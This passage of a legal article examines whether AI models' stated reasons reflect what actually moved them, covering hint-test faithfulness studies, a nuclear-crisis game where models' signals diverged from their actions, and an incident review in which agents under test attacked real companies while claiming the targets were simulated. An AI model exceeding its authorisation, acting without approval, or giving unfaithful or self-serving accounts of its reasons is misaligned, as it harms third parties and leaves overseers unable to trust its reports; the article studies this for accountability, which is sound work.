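Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite the census case as evidence that courts look only at the official's motivating reasons, but the Court also reviewed whether the evidence adequately supported the decision, and a different majority held that it did. More importantly, the algorithms they describe produce a prediction and no reasons, whereas a language model writes its reasons in ordinary language, and anyone can criticise them. But these may not be the reasons it acted on. Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that people also give false reasons, sometimes unknowingly, but they think people usually know why they acted. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true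 of a language model.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that the law needs reasons that justify a decision and should judge them by their quality alone, whatever the decision-maker's motives. An official's private motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. If any motives count, they are the institution's, which the official reconstructs when asked. Slosser and Olsen add that people tend to invent explanations for their decisions afterwards, which is a major reason legal systems began to require reviewable reasons.

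They are right about decisions to which the law allows only one answer. If a pension requires thirty years of contributions, a claimant with twenty-nine must be refused, and it hardly matters what led the clerk or the model to say so. But many decisions involve discretion. A capable model could write equally sound justifications for granting a licence and for refusing it, so a sound refusal letter does not tell the applicant why she was refused. Looking to the institution's motives does not help either, because in the census case the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's official reason.

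### The human standard

Slosser and his co-authors had earlier turned this view into a practical proposal. Slosser (2022) notes in *Thoughts on the Black Box* that a typical refusal letter contains only the relevant rules, a statement that the applicant did not meet the criteria, and instructions for appealing. Nobody asks the caseworker how much weight she gave each factor or how she overcame her biases. He would therefore hold machines to "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less". The agency would remain responsible for the decision, and people could question it in ordinary language.

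To check that a machine meets this standard, Slosser adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case. A senior civil servant, who does not know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. The final decision then joins the data the algorithm learns from.

This procedure rewards persuasion, because the algorithm learns from whatever text convinces the civil servant, and she never finds out how it arrived at its draft. If she is a good judge of legal argument, the drafts will probably become better justified, but nothing would make them more faithful to how the algorithm produced them.

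The comparison also understates what the law can demand of people. An official's letter may be brief, but there may also be evidence from colleagues, emails and, in rare cases, sworn testimony. The challengers in the census case needed all of these. EU law has already rejected the "no more" half of Slosser's formula for some automated decisions. If a clerk had turned CK down without a computer, Article 15(1)(h) would not have required an account of the principles the clerk actually applied.

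Slosser recognises several limits to the test. He intends it for large numbers of similar written cases, such as consumer complaints or applications for certain benefits, and accepts that many other decisions require more. Applicants may distrust a machine's letter even if a person would have written exactly the same words. And if current practice becomes the standard for machines, agencies that already explain too little will have less reason to improve.

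### Reasons written before the answer

The duty to give reasons serves more than one purpose, and automation affects some more than others. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck examine the duty as it applies to EU bodies, which must give reasons so that individuals can challenge their decisions and courts can review them. They find the duty a useful starting point for AI-assisted decisions but unclear in several respects. In their view, neither data protection law nor the then-draft AI Act filled the gaps.

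A court can compare a machine's statement with the file and the law as easily as it can a person's. A person deciding whether to appeal can also use the statement if it names the facts that made the difference. In the English case *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote, Lord Justice Henry mentioned a further purpose: having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and so makes a sound decision more likely.

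Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* discusses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The user can show it a worked example, tell it to think step by step, or have it split the problem into parts and solve the easiest first. In an early study with simple arithmetic and logic problems, chain-of-thought prompting made the answers more accurate and reduced fabrication.

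Ping considers whether a model's written reasoning could help an American agency's AI tool survive judicial review. The tool's decisions would have to fit the evidence. Its explanations would have to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, at least in theory, and they would have to match the reasoning the model actually followed. Ping doubts that chain-of-thought prompting achieves this. Some studies found that models began with sound reasoning but departed from it just before answering, and that written steps made fabrications harder to detect. Officials may also trust a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model decided. Better models should make fewer logical errors, but even flawless written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

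Ping bases the last requirement on *Chenery*'s rule against reasons given after the decision. But the case mainly concerns whose reasons count and when the agency must give them. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it meets the timing rule even if it is unfaithful. And once an official has adopted the model's text as the agency's reasons, a court that presumes good faith would not normally ask how the model produced it. An agency would be wise to require fidelity when it buys such a tool, but American courts do not clearly require it now.

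### Whether someone has to think

Pasquale objects to officials adopting a model's reasons in this way, even if the reasons are good. He relies partly on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the material, because a summary gave him only someone else's view of it. By this standard, a Nevada benefits referee who signs a model's draft without studying the claimant's evidence fails in her duty, even if the draft is correct.

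Experts have warned that if the referee signs a decision without noticing a factual mistake, the mistake may survive an appeal, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for hers. Pasquale makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes, such as an online application for a fishing licence.

This has limits as a general theory. The minister's duty came from a statute that gave him the task personally, and American courts put more weight on explanation than on consideration. Such a duty is also hard to enforce. In a later Australian case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale does not think a minister must read every page. He acknowledges the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would have to define rubber-stamping and detect it. Pasquale also argues that a model only predicts words and has never experienced hardship.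 That may explain why a claimant would want a person to hear her case, but it does not show that the model's reasons are wrong.

Under Pasquale's view, an auditor would also examine what the responsible person read and considered. At the water utility, the auditor would have nobody to ask, because the agent cut off the contractor at 02:10 without anyone's approval.

### Actions that affect people without being about them

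The GDPR and Article 86 both address decisions about individuals, and the cut-off at the utility was not clearly a decision about anyone. The GDPR right belongs to human beings, so the contractor, a company, cannot claim it. The technician whose log-ins prompted the cut-off is a human being, and the log-ins are probably her personal data. But she would have to show that the cut-off affected her about as seriously as a refusal of credit, and five hours without access may not be enough.

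Article 86 does not help her. It covers only systems listed in Annex III and excludes those in point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure, so it does not apply whether the agent falls under that point or outside the annex. The households that depend on the two pumping stations have no better claim, because the agent made no decision about any of them individually. Duties to keep logs and report incidents may still apply, but they mainly serve regulators.

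Even a successful request might not produce the most important information. An explanation under the GDPR covers how a person's data led to a result. The technician could learn that her new phone triggered the alarm, and that the agent would have done nothing if she had used the old one. She would not learn whether the agent could have suspended only her account, or what might have happened at the pumping stations while nobody could monitor them.

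## Experiments on whether models report the reasons that moved them

Most of the evidence on whether models report the reasons that moved them comes from experiments in which a researcher secretly gives a model a motive and then checks whether its explanation mentions that motive. This takes a few seconds with a language model, but a researcher cannot test an official's letter this way.

### The hint test

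The usual experiment needs only multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

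The result is a ratio:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose researchers ask 200 questions and the hint changes the model's answer to 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. The calculation excludes the other 150 questions because the hint did not change those answers, so the model had no such influence to report.

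The two runs differ only in the hint, so in the cases that count the hint was very probably an operative reason, though an unsure model might have changed its answer on a second try anyway. Young reduced this risk by limiting random variation in the models' output as much as the settings allowed.

For the utility's agent, the deadline for clearing alerts played the part of the hint.

### How often models acknowledge the hint

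In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion without mentioning them in their explanations. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of honesty. When further training made a model use hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

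Young's own study covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He asked each model 498 questions, 300 from a broad test of academic and professional subjects and 198 from a graduate-level science test. Across 41,832 runs, written hints changed 10,276 answers. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

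The kind of hint mattered a good deal, and so did the method of judging, as Young's figures show:

| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
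| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged the models most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. This is a problem for an auditor, because deference is much more common at work than a stolen answer key. If a supervisor had written "looks like a breach to me" on the utility's alert, the remark might well have influenced the agent without appearing among its stated reasons.

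The two right-hand columns differ because they use different methods. In one, Claude decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any chain of thought containing a keyword such as "professor" and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. Nearly all the models' texts mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them Claude did not think the reasoning relied on him. An official might similarly write that she noted the minister's call but decided the case on its merits.

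The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by keywords and panel, but seventh when judged by Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting acknowledgements. Zhao made a similar argument about claims about agents in general.

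### The chain of thought and the final answer

These rates describe the chain of thought, which many customers cannot see. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint to a wrong answer, he found:

- keywords in the chain of thought only: 55.4%;
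- keywords in both texts: 32.4%;
- keywords in neither: 11.8%;
- keywords in the final answer only: 0.5%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the extreme case. Its chain of thought contained a keyword 93% of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer in only 19.6% of cases.

Some of this gap probably has causes other than concealment. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what influenced them, so a model might reply "C" with only a line of chemistry. The keywords are also crude, because they include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which turn up in ordinary reasoning, and they miss paraphrases. Young suspects that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only correct final answers.

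Still, an auditor who has only the final answer is in a poor position, whatever the cause. The utility's engineer, for example, has a three-sentence note, and if her supplier withholds the chain of thought, she may be missing the only text that mentions the backlog.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Having the chain of thought would not solve her problem either, since she would still have to work out which of its many sentences affected the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by re-running small Qwen models on mathematics problems. They stopped the chain of thought after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

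importance of a step = chance of the same final answer with the step − chance just before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about checking for a mistake. One changed nothing, but the other led it to a sign error and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 0.42. Only about 2% of all steps in the smallest model's ordinary output moved the chance by more than 0.1.

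Du and colleagues then asked other AI models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right.

People have done no better on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates a marked sentence from a chain of thought and four earlier ones, and asked which earlier sentence would change the marked one if it were removed. The graduates were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one question, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, rather than the more obvious choice, the earlier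 sentence giving that distance.

This test is stricter than an auditor needs. The problems were so easy that the models always solved them, and removing a sentence may change the next line without changing the answer. The utility's engineer wants to know what led to the cut-off, not why the agent phrased a line as it did.

Du and colleagues also ran a hint test that is more troubling for lawyers. They gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which online readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. Agreement with the cue's verdict rose from 37% to 95%. The share of chains of thought with at least one important step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases the cue had in effect settled the verdict before the model wrote any reasons, and even sentences that mentioned the cue made little difference.

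A chain of thought satisfies the courts' rule against reasons given after a decision, because the model writes it before giving its answer. But the answer may already have been fixed when the model began writing.

Researchers can sometimes detect this by reading a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used such readings to show that models often committed to an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. As of December 2026, these readings can support or cast doubt on a stated rationale, but they are not reliable or complete enough to replace re-running the model.

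### Whether leaving out the hint matters

Several researchers think that the hint test makes chains of thought look less informative than they are. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a reply from an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the usual hints are trivial. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so it is not surprising that the hint goes unmentioned. To plan a complicated deception, however, the model probably needs the chain of thought as working space.

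METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues that varied in difficulty. One clue was an email with instructions to add 4 to the solution of a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. The model plausibly failed both to show the steps and to mention the clue in only three of them. OpenAI's o3, used as a detector, read the chains of thought without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions.

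This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help someone catch a model using a clue. But METR's main result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a text counts as faithful if it shows every major step or mentions the clue. Suppose the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model could write that it saw this sum in a dream, work it out correctly and still count as faithful. That would satisfy a monitor, because the sum reveals that the model used the clue, but a court would call the dream a false reason. METR also needed what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably.

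In the utility case, the agent would probably need to write things down to work out what the contractor's connection carries and the order of steps for disabling it, but a deadline could influence the agent without it writing anything. A chain of thought may therefore be a good record of how an agent carried out a plan but a poor one of why it preferred that plan.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test on different grounds. They argue that any short account of a huge computation must leave things out, so a rationale that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. Many of these counted as faithful under other tests, including more than half for some models. One such test replaces the whole chain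 of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it.

They also re-ran each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% over 16 tries with Google's gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% with the other two models. Extra tries hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or in visual marks beside the answer.

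The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the professor in only one run out of eight would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 16 runs (1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88). Occasional mentions are useful to an auditor who can re-run the agent, but the contractor gets only one note, which may not mention the professor.

The test with three dots also measures something other than candour, namely whether the chain of thought affects the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, which might then produce the answer C. The text would pass the test because it affected the answer, even though it left out the reason for its slant. Someone at the utility would be doing much the same if a deadline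 led them to write up the evidence of an attack selectively.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not always a lie, and even imperfect explanations can be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and AI judges predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Better predictions would help the utility's engineer decide whether to leave the agent running.

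### Changing the reason the model gave

In the hint test, researchers look for an influence they planted, whereas an auditor usually starts with a reason the agent has stated. She can change the factor the agent called decisive and see whether the action changes as the stated reason implies. A match is called counterfactual consistency. In *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) express it as a score. They run the model on the original prompt and on a version with the supposedly decisive factor altered. The score is 0 if the reasoning explains the difference in behaviour and −1 if it does not.

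If the utility agent's note is accurate, deleting the odd log-ins should stop the cut-off. One run with the log-ins and one without would not be enough to test this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because removing a comma can unexpectedly change what a model does. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on a single changed answer, but repeating the runs and adding a control largely solves it.

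Suppose the agent cuts off the contractor in 46 of 50 runs on the original evidence, 45 of 50 when the engineer changes only the date format, and 4 of 50 when she deletes the log-ins. The log-ins clearly affected the decision. If the agent still cut off the contractor in 44 of 50 runs without them, the claim about the attack would fail. Investigators used resampling tests like this one after real incidents in 2026.

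*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) usefully varies the method by having the model itself propose the smallest change to its input that would alter its decision. The engineer could ask the agent what evidence would have led it to suspend only one account, then supply that evidence and see what it does. A court would distrust the answer because the agent gave it after acting, but the engineer could check it as a prediction within minutes. The CJEU suggested that CK might learn how different data would have changed her score, which would require the same type of prediction.

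In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the researchers edited the model's own working and left the evidence unchanged. The model first wrote something like a checklist, then made a decision. Each edit called for a different correct decision, so a model that really used its checklist would decide differently. Suppose the agent had written "narrower option available: no". The engineer could change "no" to "yes" and let the agent continue. If it still cut off all the contractor's access, that line had probably made no difference.

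Counterfactual consistency suits a legal audit better than the hint test, because it tests the reason the decision-maker gave. But it can't reveal reasons the rationale left out. If the agent needed both the log-ins and the deadline to act, a note citing only the log-ins would pass, as it would under Roberts's test in the census case. To find the deadline's influence, the engineer has to suspect it and delete the deadline too. She can look for other possible reasons in the agent's instructions, its chain of thought and anything else it read that night.

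### Public signals and private reasoning in a simulated nuclear crisis

Unlike exam questions, the games in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gave models a reason to mislead others. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model privately assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

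Claude's and GPT-5.2's signals matched their actions 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's matched 50% of the time. At low stakes, Claude's matched 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. A rival who had judged Claude by its early turns would have trusted it too much later. For the same reason, an auditor should be wary of treating an agent's record on routine tasks as evidence that its statements in an emergency are reliable.

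In one game, Claude publicly signalled nuclear posturing but chose to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. Its action did not match what it told its opponent, but in its private text Claude wrote that it was escalating because its military position was catastrophic. This is another gap between final answer and chain of thought, but the game allowed bluffing, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would mislead their own operators.

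The match between private reasoning and action also does not establish that the reasoning influenced the action. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and escalated to the same nuclear threat on that turn. A reviewer who checked only whether Claude had considered the risks would have concluded that it had. Someone would have to re-run the turn without the warning to find out whether it had any effect.

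Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the affected model was informed. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned this into all-out nuclear war. Anyone comparing the rationale with the outcome would conclude that GPT-5.2 had lied or acted irrationally. The main text explains the accident, but a footnote still says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. An agent's record should therefore store the action it selected separately from the action carried out. At the utility, for example, a faulty script could turn an order to suspend one account into a total cut-off.

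### Whether a post hoc rationale is still evidence

All these experiments assume that a rationale is valuable to the extent that it reports what moved the model. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption for accountability. They start from the definition Brandes takes from Bovens, in which an actor answers to a forum. On their reading, the forum judges the explanation it receives because it cannot observe what went on inside the actor. Even a post hoc rationale would then be evidence, since it shows which values the model appeals to and may help trace them to its training. They call the model a "proxy actor" to make clear that they do not regard it as a person who can bear blame.

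They tested this on LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They further trained one copy of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating from a public collection, and another copy on inverted versions of the rules written by GPT-5-mini. The copies and the original models then had to choose and justify an action in each of 100 dilemmas. In one type of dilemma, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner. In the other, an administrator sees an unqualified candidate chosen through favouritism. Two authors sorted 180 rationales per model by the kind of reason given, without knowing which version had written them.

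The original LLaMA cited safety rules in 40% of its rationales and moral principles in another 40%. After it was trained on the inverted rules, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The figure for Pixtral was about 65%, though many of its outputs were incoherent. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its rationales remained moral. Phrases from the training data also reappeared in the models' justifications. An auditor who saw such a change after an update would have good reason to examine the training data.

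However, the instructions in the prompt could override the training. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, every LLaMA version, including the one trained on inverted rules, gave only moral reasons. With the opposite instructions, the original LLaMA appealed to self-interest 85% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that responsibility is spread across whoever chose the data, trained the model and wrote the prompt. That is reasonable, but it also means that a company can improve its agent's stated reasons by editing a paragraph of instructions. A reader of the rationales could not tell whether the agent's decisions had improved as well.

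The study was also limited to small models, a single short justification in each case, and dilemmas that were all variations on two stories. GPT-5-mini's writing style may account for some of the differences in language. The two AI judges who scored a larger set of responses agreed only weakly on whether a model's stated rule fitted its action. The paper is also inconsistent about which choice was safe, since keeping the secret is the safety goal in its design but the misaligned choice in its results. Most importantly, nobody re-ran the dilemmas with a stated reason removed, so the study cannot show whether any of the reasons affected the model's choice.

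The argument describes fairly accurately what courts usually do, and it resembles Cohen's defence of insincere reasons. But a forum that can ask questions can also ask whether the account it is given is true. The challengers in the census case did so and won.

A model's stated reasons are better evidence about its habits than about any one decision. If the utility collected a thousand of its agent's notes and found that mentions of clearing the queue had doubled since the supplier's last update, the engineer would have good reason to investigate. She would still have to rerun the agent without the deadline to learn whether the deadline caused the cut-off at 02:10.

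## How investigators tested a model's stated belief after real incidents

In July 2026, two organisations disclosed or discovered that AI agents being tested had acted against real people and companies. The agents had written that their targets were simulated. If they had good grounds for this factual claim, their conduct would look more like a mistake than an attack. Investigators therefore had to find out whether the evidence supported the claim and whether the agents would have acted differently without it.

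### Four incidents and a withdrawn explanation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents from tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In each run, the model worked for 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

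- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software index. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all of them probably run by security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of these machines to enter a firm's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
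- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to a third party, and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

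On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In effect, Anthropic had first presumed that its models acted in good faith, as American courts presume of officials. It then examined those incidents using five methods.

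### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic mainly read what the models wrote as they worked. At action 81 of the 1,881 in its transcript, Mythos 5 wrote that the software index's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real index would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners later installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

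Opus 4.7 called its target a real website with 433 real users, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens, or fragments of text, considering whether the internet was real. It ran tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

A lawyer would call these texts a contemporaneous record, and Mythos 5's record would look good in court because the model gave the same reason throughout, starting before it published the package. Its private reasoning mostly agreed with its stated rationale, whereas internal emails in the census case contradicted the Secretary's public reason. One cause of the difference is that several people with different aims wrote the census file, while Mythos 5 wrote all the reasoning in its transcript. The contrary evidence was in the results its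 tools returned.

Anthropic also measured how much a model's written reasoning can mislead a reviewer. It ran an AI monitor, designed to review transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, actions and results. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

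The method's main limitation is familiar from the hint tests: models do not write down everything that influences them.

### Questioning a paused model

Anthropic also truncated transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's reply. The utility's engineer could do the same by truncating her agent's transcript at 02:10, before the agent knew how the cut-off would turn out.

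Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of replies. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The rate should have risen, because the model had by then seen more evidence that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question described its reply as a private note that operators would not read. It did so in 27% of those replies, compared with 13% of replies to an ordinary question. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, but when asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered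 it to 1–2%.

In 89% of its replies, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, and in 75% the model said it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

This is similar to cross-examination. As often happens with a witness, asking Opus 4.7 for details exposed an unsupported claim. But a witness remembers her earlier answers and has to defend them, whereas the models had to do so only when Anthropic asked a second question in the same conversation. Otherwise, each reply came from a separate run without access to the others. The wording of questions also affected the answers. When Anthropic told the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased, the model at least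 partly agreed in every reply. The leading question may explain some of that agreement.

In another test, the research model indicated in 225 of 300 replies that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A model that sincerely thought its target was fake could do both without contradicting itself. The question is then whether it had good grounds for that belief.

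### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

To test Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation, Anthropic showed each of the model's tool results to a separate copy of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classed 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly classed only three results, about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% came from a real system.

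For the research model, Anthropic used only the evidence from when the model was deliberating about the internet. A separate copy of the model classed 66% of this evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

The legal counterpart is contradicting evidence, one of the grounds in *State Farm*. A court has to compare the explanation with the evidence, on its own or with experts' help. Anthropic could instead ask an equally capable reader that had not yet done anything it needed to justify. The result makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 was unable to recognise a real system.

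The comparison is a little unfair to the models, however, because the fresh copies lacked the context, some of which suggested a simulation. The instructions ruled out internet access, and the exercise had begun on a simulated network. Anyone with that background would reasonably discount a few odd signs. But it does not justify discounting almost all of them for more than a thousand actions, particularly since Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The research model, to its credit, did run tests, but it misread the results.

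### Biased reasoning and lying

Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying its actions. Unlike a liar, a biased reasoner may believe what it states, because the bias has already affected how it reads the evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. But it noted that the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, so they could not all be honest reports of what it believed.

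Biased reasoning doesn't fit the legal categories well. A pretext hides the real reason, but a biased reasoner may not be hiding another one. A biased official who believes her own argument could meet Schwartzman's duty of sincerity and still be badly wrong. The better legal tool is the ordinary comparison of reasons with evidence, which doesn't require a court to find bad faith.

Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest actions. Anthropic's final training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower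 is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

### Re-running the model with edited evidence

Anthropic used resampling tests to check whether the models' belief that they were in a simulation affected what they did, which none of these methods establishes. It restarted a model at a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence the model saw, and counted how often the model still took the action. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses.

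| Model and stated reason | What Anthropic changed | Runs that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the target is simulated | Nothing | about 45% |
| | Added signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| | Added a line stating outright that it was real | 0% by the original route |
| Research model: the target is simulated | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
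| Opus 4.7: the target is real but authorised | Nothing | about 69% |
| | Added a record of a long-established business | about 67% |
| | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The Mythos 5 figures come from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With the added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not noticeably change. In one run, it wrote that the index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

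This is strong evidence against the stated rationale, but the belief did have some influence. When Anthropic added the line saying that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It seems that it stopped only when it could no longer deny that the target was real, and that the likelihood of harm made little difference before that point. A more accurate rationale would have been that it had no conclusive proof that the target was real, which is a much worse reason for attacking someone than a well-founded belief that nobody is there.

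An auditor who tested only the outright statement would have concluded that the stated reason affected the model's action, but testing only the weaker signs would have made that reason seem irrelevant. The utility's engineer should likewise test the model with log-ins that look more and less suspicious, as well as with the log-ins deleted.

Opus 4.7's stated reason matched its behaviour much better. Signs of permission changed what it did, but further proof that the company was real did not, as one would expect if it acted because it thought it had authorisation. Most of the activity that remained after Anthropic added the banner was reading public pages or user data. The stated reason was reasonably faithful, but it was a bad reason because nobody had given the model permission, and the model questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

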